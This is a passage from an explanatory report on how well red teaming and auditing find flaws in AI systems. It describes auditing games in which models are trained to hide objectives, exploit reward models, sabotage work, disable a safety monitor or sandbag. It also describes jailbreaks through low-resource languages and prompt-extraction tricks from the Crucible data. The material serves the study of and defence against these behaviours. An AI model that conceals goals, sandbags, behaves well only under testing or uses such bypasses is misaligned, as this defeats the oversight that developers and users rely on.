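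The premortem may also draw attention away from a group's own decisions. Gandhi (2021) ran four studies on tasks that included predicting basketball play-offs, meeting health goals and solving anagrams. People listed at least two reasons for an imagined result and then had a chance to improve their actual result. The premortem reduced overconfidence but led people to blame causes outside their control. In a premortem on the e-mail assistant, staff might list hackers and careless customers but omit the deletions they had approved themselves.

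In a more encouraging example from Klein, a team was developing software to help military officers plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had previously kept quiet said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention. People on the project knew about both the risk and the fix, and they needed permission to speak more than they needed help imagining what could go wrong. But Klein is the method's best-known advocate and had every reason to choose an anecdote in which it worked.

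### Choosing, paying and checking the inspector

Companies often choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives the inspectors a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, to test a different arrangement. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

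Under the old system's formal safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. They concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

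The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
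- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

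Across all the pollutants, the old system's auditors reported a share of readings within the limit that was 29 percentage points higher than the engineers found. Under the new system, the gap was about five points, roughly 80 per cent smaller. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

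About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Emissions at plants in the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) compared with the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme one per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

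Each plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the fee and the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes one at a time. The funder's summary of the study, *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, credits "independent audits" with the more accurate reports, but independence alone may not explain them.

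They also argue that some parts would be unlikely to work alone. An auditor who was paid a larger fee but not checked could simply keep the money. Checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution in that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing and had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the old system after one of their clients there had received a surprise visit, which is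 tentative evidence that the checks helped.

A government or industry body could copy much of this for AI by assigning external red teams to developers, paying the teams from a common fund and having another team repeat a sample of their tests. Scoped red teaming suits this best, because a second team can run the same prompts on the same version of a model and compare the results. Open-ended red teaming has no equivalent of the repeat reading, because when one team reports no new risks and a second also finds none, the first may still not have searched properly.

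The auditors in Gujarat also knew exactly what to measure. They failed to measure and report it honestly, so the experiment gives no evidence that an independent inspector is better at thinking of a risk that everyone else has missed. It applies to cases where a risk is already on the list and reviewers might otherwise prefer not to find it.

### Reopening a settled question

When a group has come to regard a known risk as normal, a critic has to persuade people who have already considered the matter. The closest laboratory equivalent is escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue with a losing course of action or put more into it. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied this experimentally in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed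 groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of the groups.

This exercise is closer to the problem than a new business case, but it can't reproduce the years of approvals that preceded the NASA managers' discussion of the O-rings. The participants also didn't have to worry about disappointing a superior or defending something they had already approved. Any success in the laboratory may therefore be harder to repeat in a company.

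The evidence from Nemeth and colleagues suggests that a devil's advocate is a poor choice for the task. If an assigned objection mostly makes people think of more reasons for their existing view, it should be least effective with a team that has been collecting such reasons at every release. The staff responsible for the e-mail assistant would point out that no customer had complained, and might leave the meeting more confident.

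Genuine dissenters have a better chance, but Roger Boisjoly sincerely believed that the O-rings could kill people and still could not stop the launch. In the experiments, the dissenter had the same standing as the rest of the group, whereas Boisjoly's managers at Thiokol had the final say. An organisation can let its critics bypass the people whose judgement they dispute, as Israel did with its devil's advocate unit. Someone with authority is then more likely to hear the objection, but the experiments did not test reporting lines.

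The auditors in Gujarat compared each reading with a limit that the plant could not change, and sent the result to a regulator that could cut off the plant's electricity, so they did not need to persuade the plant of anything. The equivalent for the e-mail assistant would be a maximum rate of deletions, fixed before the first release, and a report to somebody outside the product team. The question could then be raised again without any manager first having to agree that the original decision was wrong.

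Even so, the regulator still tolerated violations. It sent closure warnings or ordered disconnections in more than 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the legal limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases below one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

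## Tests in which the flaw was planted in advance

In Gujarat, the researchers could calculate how much the auditors had missed because engineers went back and repeated the readings. But no one has a complete list of a language model's faults, so if a red team reports six problems, the developer can't tell how many it missed. Some researchers solve this by planting a flaw. They then know how many flaws there were to find and can count the misses, whereas other designs can at best estimate that number.

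Researchers call such a test an auditing game. One group, the builders, trains a model to have a fault and checks that the fault appears in situations meant to trigger it. The builders often also train the model not to reveal the fault when asked. A second group, the investigators, gets the model, a set of tools and a deadline, but isn't told what the fault is. After the investigators submit their conclusions, the builders reveal what they did. Researchers usually call the builders the red team and the investigators the blue team, although the investigators do what a red team does at a developer.

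Some games also include models with no planted flaw, to catch investigators who report a flaw in every model. Suppose builders train 20 copies of the hypothetical e-mail assistant to delete messages and leave another 10 unaltered. If the investigators identify the flaw in 12 of the 20 and wrongly report a flaw in 3 of the 10, their detection rate is 60 per cent and their false alarm rate is 30 per cent.

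### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A chatbot can learn to do this at the user's expense.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the builders made the model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend a film or give a country's population in brackets. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. A user who asked about photosynthesis might get a list of documentaries at the end of the answer. Anyone who chatted with the model for long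 enough could see these odd habits, but the investigators had to work out the objective behind them.

Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. According to Techzine, a technology news site, they interpreted the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), manipulated its prompts and analysed its training data.

Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent. Four teams are also too few to show how much of the difference between success and failure came from access, and how much from skill or luck. Having the same teams play again with different tools wouldn't settle this, because they would already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives this as a reason to use AI agents as investigators, since researchers can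 start an agent afresh as often as they like.

How well a technique appears to work may also depend on details of how the builders planted the flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from a different base, using the same invented documents but a simpler method for the later training. Marks and colleagues had found two ways of prompting the original model to write about the biases, one of which worked in 1.2 per cent of samples and the other in 11.4 per cent. Both almost completely failed on the replica.

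### Automated investigators

Anthropic gave the original game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

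Parallel attempts help only if there is a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. If ten agents each had an independent 13 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), but the developer would still have up to ten different theories to choose from.

Anthropic also used the original game to develop the agent, so these figures may not reflect how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a better basis for comparison because it uses a larger set of 56 models, trained with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flattered every user, another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and a third wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem.

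For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues made four models, training two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using a milder form of training for one model in each pair and a stronger form for the other. They reported that without this second training, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about nine per cent. The stronger form reduced both rates to about two per cent or less.

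The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (units of text), it submitted ten guesses, and a judge model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model in each set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
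|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many prompts | A helper model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | A helper model writes varied questions and the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
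| The same three tools without the helper | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent can read suspicious conversations collected by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's activations to try to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the harder models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that chose a tool based on results from the easier models could therefore make its red team worse at testing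 the harder ones.

### From evidence to a correct conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this measure but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason was that the agent often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it. Another reason was that a tool could displace better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's theories. With Petri, the agent found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found another, excessive concern for animals, in only 37 runs, down from 60.

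In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but misunderstood it. One model became much more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An employee could misread an accurate log in the same way, so a developer can record a fault and still miss it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own release process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 test conversations with the settings Anthropic uses before a real release. A researcher who has a similar role in the company's actual audits had two hours to classify the models.

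The researcher classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the benign models. But the automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged sabotage by the other two as well, but the auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, many describing lesser misbehaviour, into one report. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

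A manager who read only the final report would have had no reason to stop two of the saboteurs, and NASA's senior reviewers were in much the same position.

Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs' scores stand out less. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have been obvious from their scores alone. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest error to be much harder to detect.

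### How much access helps

More access does not always produce more findings. Anthropic reports that its agent needed interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and a search of the training data to do well in the 2025 game. In *AuditBench*, the three most successful tools did not use the model's internals, though they required more control over the input format than an ordinary chat window gives. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on all the models with the stronger training.

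Some large effects don't show up in the averages. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics raised this to eight, because it showed topics such as AI governance, which the agent then asked about. Another tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, raised it to 14. But prefilling with a helper model raised it to 15 without using any model internals.

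There is stronger evidence that access to training data helps. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models with a concealed bias towards one politician. Standard sets of prompts detected nothing until the investigators knew who the politician was, and little after that. An automated check of the training data did pick out harmful examples. That would be a good reason for an external red team to ask for the data, which developers may not provide in real engagements.

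Planted flaws may exaggerate this advantage, though. The builders plant a flaw by putting it into the training data, so the data is bound to contain evidence of it. If a flaw in a real model emerged from millions of unremarkable examples, a search might find no document that reveals the flaw.

Knowing what to look for can matter as much as access. When Anthropic's researchers told a different agent which behaviour to test for, its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The behaviours and models differed from those in the 2025 game, so the gap between 88 and 13 per cent does not measure how much the hint helped. But the gap fits the distinction between scoped and open-ended red teaming, and it suggests that a team's success on a listed risk is a poor predictor of its chance of finding an unlisted one.

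### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. False alarms take up a developer's staff time, and staff who investigate enough of them may stop taking the reports seriously.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, included sound models as well as flawed ones. They used statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare, which are much simpler than chatbots. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as an underestimate of the risk for some group of patients, and left another eight unaltered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times, using only the predictions the model returned.

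GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 80 to 99 per cent. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of its type. A program that the researchers wrote for this task, knowing what kinds of flaw to expect, found all 24.

But GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models. Across the whole study, 60 per cent of the reports Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real in the model that was too small or too local to count. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described things the researchers could not find in the model.

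Suppose one model in 20 has a serious flaw and the developer treats any reported problem as an alarm. At these rates, about 19 alarms in 20 would concern sound models, so the developer would learn almost nothing from an alarm. Using the order of the reported problems would partly help. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first, whereas on sound models the first item passed the check in only six of 24 runs. If the developer checked only the first item, about one alarm in six would concern a flawed model. That would still mean a lot of wasted work, but it might be acceptable for a medical model.

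*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that investigators could not reliably distinguish language models that deliberately underperformed on tests from those that did not.

### From a planted flaw to a real organisation

The investigators in these games knew they were looking for a fault. Even Liu and Yang's prompt, which did not mention planted flaws, listed the three kinds of problem to report. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they did not test what GPT-6 Astra would find without that help.

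Investigators in an auditing game know there is a flaw to find, but an organisation gets no such notice about a risk it has come to accept as normal. An investigator who saw the e-mail assistant delete a message would record it as a likely answer, while an employee might remember that a manager had already accepted it. The investigator also has no earlier decision to defend and would not delay a release by reporting the problem.

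Auditing games are therefore most informative about risks that nobody thought of or tested for. They also measure only the first step, which is whether someone finds the fault. Treutlein and colleagues came closest to testing a real process, because they used the company's own settings and a person who does the job. But he knew it was a game, and his verdict did not delay a product.

A developer could test its reviewers more directly by planting faults in its own draft risk reports. It might add a test that was run with outgoing email turned off, or a threshold that changed between two releases without explanation, and count how many reviewers objected. The reviewers would know that faults were sometimes planted, but not when. The developer would have to make sure that no real release depended on the altered report. None of these studies tried this method.

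Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues think that theirs may be easier to find, because narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues warn that deliberate training may produce flaws that are harder to detect than accidental ones, though they also see reasons why the opposite could be true. Sheshadri and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by varying the training and recommending that others test their tools on many kinds of model. They also acknowledge that the base model had faults of its own, so an agent could find a real fault and still be scored as failing.

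How easily a fault is found also depends on how openly the model displays it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer clinical questions. An auditing agent found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. When the agent could only question the model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A natural fault that never appears in the reasoning could be much harder to find than these results suggest.

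Anthropic's researchers concede that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but value them because the correct answer is known. One of their agents, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read through many suspicious conversations to identify them. The researchers have also used their agents on real models. In the release tests of Claude Opus 4, the same agent found that two copies of the model very often began to express spiritual bliss when they talked to each other for long enough. The agent can evidently find odd, unplanted behaviour, but it is unknown how many other oddities it missed in that model.

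In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues also found natural behaviours, using a method they had tested on planted ones. They retrain a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, which can reveal whether the model already had it in a situation the auditor didn't think of. The auditor still has to suspect the behaviour to supply the examples. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

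Realistic audits are difficult to arrange. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from which to build its tests. Their measure of how well the test conversations passed for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic tests. But most of the conversations could still be distinguished from real ones, and a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could have done so in both the more and the less realistic tests.

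## What different testers find on the same AI system

Outside an auditing game, nobody has a list of a model's flaws to compare with a red team's report. The developer has a record of what its testers tried and found, and sometimes a second record from another team. Statisticians can use these records to estimate how much the testers missed, but their methods rely on assumptions that usually don't hold in red teaming.

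### Inference from a clean result

Suppose the e-mail assistant's developer runs 3,000 test sessions and the assistant never forwards a private message. If the sessions are independent and amount to a random sample of real use, the developer can put an upper bound on the failure rate. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. For 3,000 sessions, this 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the assistant failed more often than that, the developer would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

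For 3,000 sessions the bound is 0.1 per cent. If customers then use the assistant 10 million times, the clean test is still compatible with 10,000 forwarded messages. The developer would need three million clean sessions to bring that number down to ten.

A red-team tester chooses inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, and chooses each new one after reading the last answer, so the attempts are not a random sample. Three thousand determined attacks on one weakness are better evidence about that weakness than 3,000 ordinary messages would be, but they don't show how often the system fails in areas nobody tested. If every session was in English, the failure rate in Portuguese could be anything. One tester's attempts also tend to be variations on a few ideas, so 3,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent trials.

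A clean test result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn. They also report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies therefore released the models with additional safeguards, although nobody had shown that the models could give such help.

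### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/n bound describes the worst case that a test with no failures allows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict what will happen when a model gets far more prompts than its developer tested.

Jones and colleagues rely on the fact that a language model's output is partly random. The same prompt may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. This measure distinguishes a prompt that nearly worked from one that had no chance of working, while an ordinary test records only that the model didn't fail in either case.

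To make a forecast, the researchers measure this probability for a few hundred prompts and convert each value p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Extending the line to a larger n predicts how dangerous the worst prompt in a larger set will be. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, which gives reasons to expect this shape in the upper tails of many distributions.

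Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst prompt in a typical 100 has a 1-in-100-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros halves, from eight to four, and on the fitted line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then get a harmful answer one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one time in ten. A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

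Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without safeguards wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used samples of between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in sets of up to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the true values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72 per cent were within that range. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could persuade a developer that a model is safe to release.

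A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, though far narrower than the range a clean test leaves open. The main experiments also measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model without generating any answers. A model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated complete answers and searched them for telling keywords. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, but this approach takes much more computation.

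Another of their results is that harm can be likely across many prompts even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 50,000 prompts has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 per cent. A red team that looked for one reliable attack would find none and might report that the safeguards worked.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether an automated red team should generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts led to the correct choice 63 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the time when the choice made a large difference. Always picking the option that was better more often was correct 54 per cent of the time.

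The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. The researchers did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers or customers who find a new use for it. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. The method extends scoped testing, but it can't reveal a risk that the developer never listed, because someone has to name a harmful behaviour before anyone can measure its probability.

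### Estimating the total from the overlap

When two teams test the same system, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose an internal team finds 40 flaws and an external team finds 30, with 12 in common. The external team has found 12 of the internal team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the flaws, then its 30 flaws are 30 per cent of the total, and the total is 100:

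40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain. The estimate is imprecise even when its assumptions hold, because with numbers this small, any total from about 65 to 130 flaws is plausible.

If the teams have 20 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 60. They have found 50 between them, so only ten seem to remain. But the calculation assumes that one team finding a flaw doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. Teams that use the same tools or know the product in the same way will look in the same places and find more of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

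The error can be large. For example, a system might have 100 flaws, 60 of which neither team would ever think to look for. If each team independently finds half of the other 40, they find 20 each, with 10 in common. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is only the number of flaws these teams were capable of finding. The estimate leaves out the other 60, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

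The estimate can also be too high. If the developer puts chemists on one team and network specialists on the other, their findings will barely overlap, however many flaws the system has. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. One team may report that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages, while another lists 15 such instructions as separate flaws.

A developer can still learn something from the calculation if it treats a high overlap with suspicion. A low overlap between teams with similar skills is a fairly strong sign that there is more to find. The published accounts of the AI exercises described below don't give the number of findings that teams or testers had in common, so outsiders can't do the calculation for them, but software companies have kept better records.

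### Browser flaws found by staff and outsiders

Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Bounty hunters had reported 28 per cent of the flaws that Chrome patched and listed in its security advisories, and 24 per cent of Firefox's. Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 reports, and Firefox about $570,000 for 190. Both programmes compared well on cost with hiring full-time security researchers.

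So outsiders reported roughly a quarter of the repaired flaws in products that already had professional security teams. This does not show that staff would have missed them, because an employee might have found the same flaws a month later. The other three-quarters may also include flaws that outsiders reported without claiming a reward.

A decade later, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues studied this question with a larger set of records in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They worked out who had submitted each of 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders sent 48 per cent of the Chromium reports and 30 per cent of the Firefox reports. These figures include duplicates, so they are not directly comparable with those of Finifter and colleagues.

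Duplicate reports show how often someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already reported. In the stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, 8.6 per cent of Chromium's flaws and 9.3 per cent of Firefox's were rediscovered in this way. Developers were fixing flaws within about 80 days on average for Chromium and 74 for Firefox, and nobody can rediscover a flaw that has been fixed, so the low overlap doesn't by itself show that a great many flaws remained. The figures also count rediscovery by anyone, including one outsider repeating another, so they don't measure the overlap between staff and outsiders.

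Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and staff reported significantly different types of flaw. This difference is better evidence that outsiders complement an internal team than the share of reports is. However, the flaws that bounty hunters reported also differed from those that real attackers exploited, so bounty hunters did not imitate attackers well even though they worked outside the company. The researchers suggest paying bounty hunters more for the types of flaw that attackers exploit.

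Browser flaws are easier to study this way than language model failures. A browser flaw is usually a specific error in the code that a patch can remove, and everyone agrees that an attacker should not be able to take over the machine. With a language model, thousands of different wordings may trigger the same failure, there may be no single repair, and people may disagree about whether it is a failure. The browser records give reason to expect that outside AI testers will add something, but they do not show how much.

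### The unpublished exercise in Arlington

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying WIRED's reporting. The exercise was part of a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The targets were Meta's Llama language model, a platform for building AI models, a generator of video avatars and a security product.

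Testers got Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. If the companies' own tests were mainly in English, the language failures would clearly illustrate a risk that somebody had thought of but not fully tested. The published accounts don't include what the companies' staff already knew.

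Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) almost certainly describe the same exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The conference, the month, the number of companies and Humane Intelligence's role all match, although they refer only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online contest with 457 participants, slightly fewer than the 40 people in the press account. In that separate contest, participants tried to make three models give harmful advice about food, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the plots of films.

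Kennedy and colleagues do not say how many findings there were, so the figure of 139 comes from press reports. That is nearly two per person per day, a lot for skilled testers facing unfamiliar products, which suggests that the systems were not hard to break. But without the full report, outsiders can't check how the organisers counted near-duplicates, how serious the failures were, or what they compared a method with before calling it new.

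People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies may have learned of the failures in their own products. Other developers, whose models may have failed in the same languages, had no published report to learn from.

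The organisers had also asked the testers to judge the NIST list of generative AI risks that they used to classify their findings. The Decoder reported that some of the list's categories were too vague to be useful. An exercise with a set scope can therefore reveal problems with that scope if someone asks the testers about it.

### Automated and manual attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses far more data, collected from a free website called Crucible that their company, Dreadnode, runs. Users of the site try to make language models reveal a hidden piece of text. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. The study largely avoids the problem of unreliable judges because it is clear whether a model has revealed the text.

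Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. The researchers classified each session as manual or automated by the number and timing of the attempts, and in less obvious cases they also used a language model to analyse the session.

Two successful attacks show how automated and human testing differ. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a secret table called "concessions". An automated attack failed 613 times and then succeeded with a request that misspelt the name as "confessions". Few people would have persisted that long. In another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by asking the model to write only the answer to a riddle, so that the user could guess the question. A program that varied one kind of request might never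 have tried the riddle.

The difference in success rates may be due as much to the users as to the automation. People chose their own methods, and someone who writes a program is likely to be more skilled or more determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The classification also skews the comparison, because its first rules labelled sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, which put nearly everyone who gave up early in the manual group.

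Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a different selection effect, which is that people tend to automate their attacks on harder challenges. This should lower automation's overall success rate, and comparing results within each challenge removes the effect. Automated attacks had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, though in many of those the rate came from only a handful of users. Automation probably does help, but a study that randomly assigned people to a method might find a much smaller advantage than 22 percentage points.

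Automated attacks also involve more attempts than manual sessions, which averaged eight. The study gives an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, which can't be right, because 868 sessions of that length would contain more attempts than the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 70 per automated session. If a developer pays for each query, or blocks users after a certain number of failures, manual testers may find more with the same number of attempts.

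### Two attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

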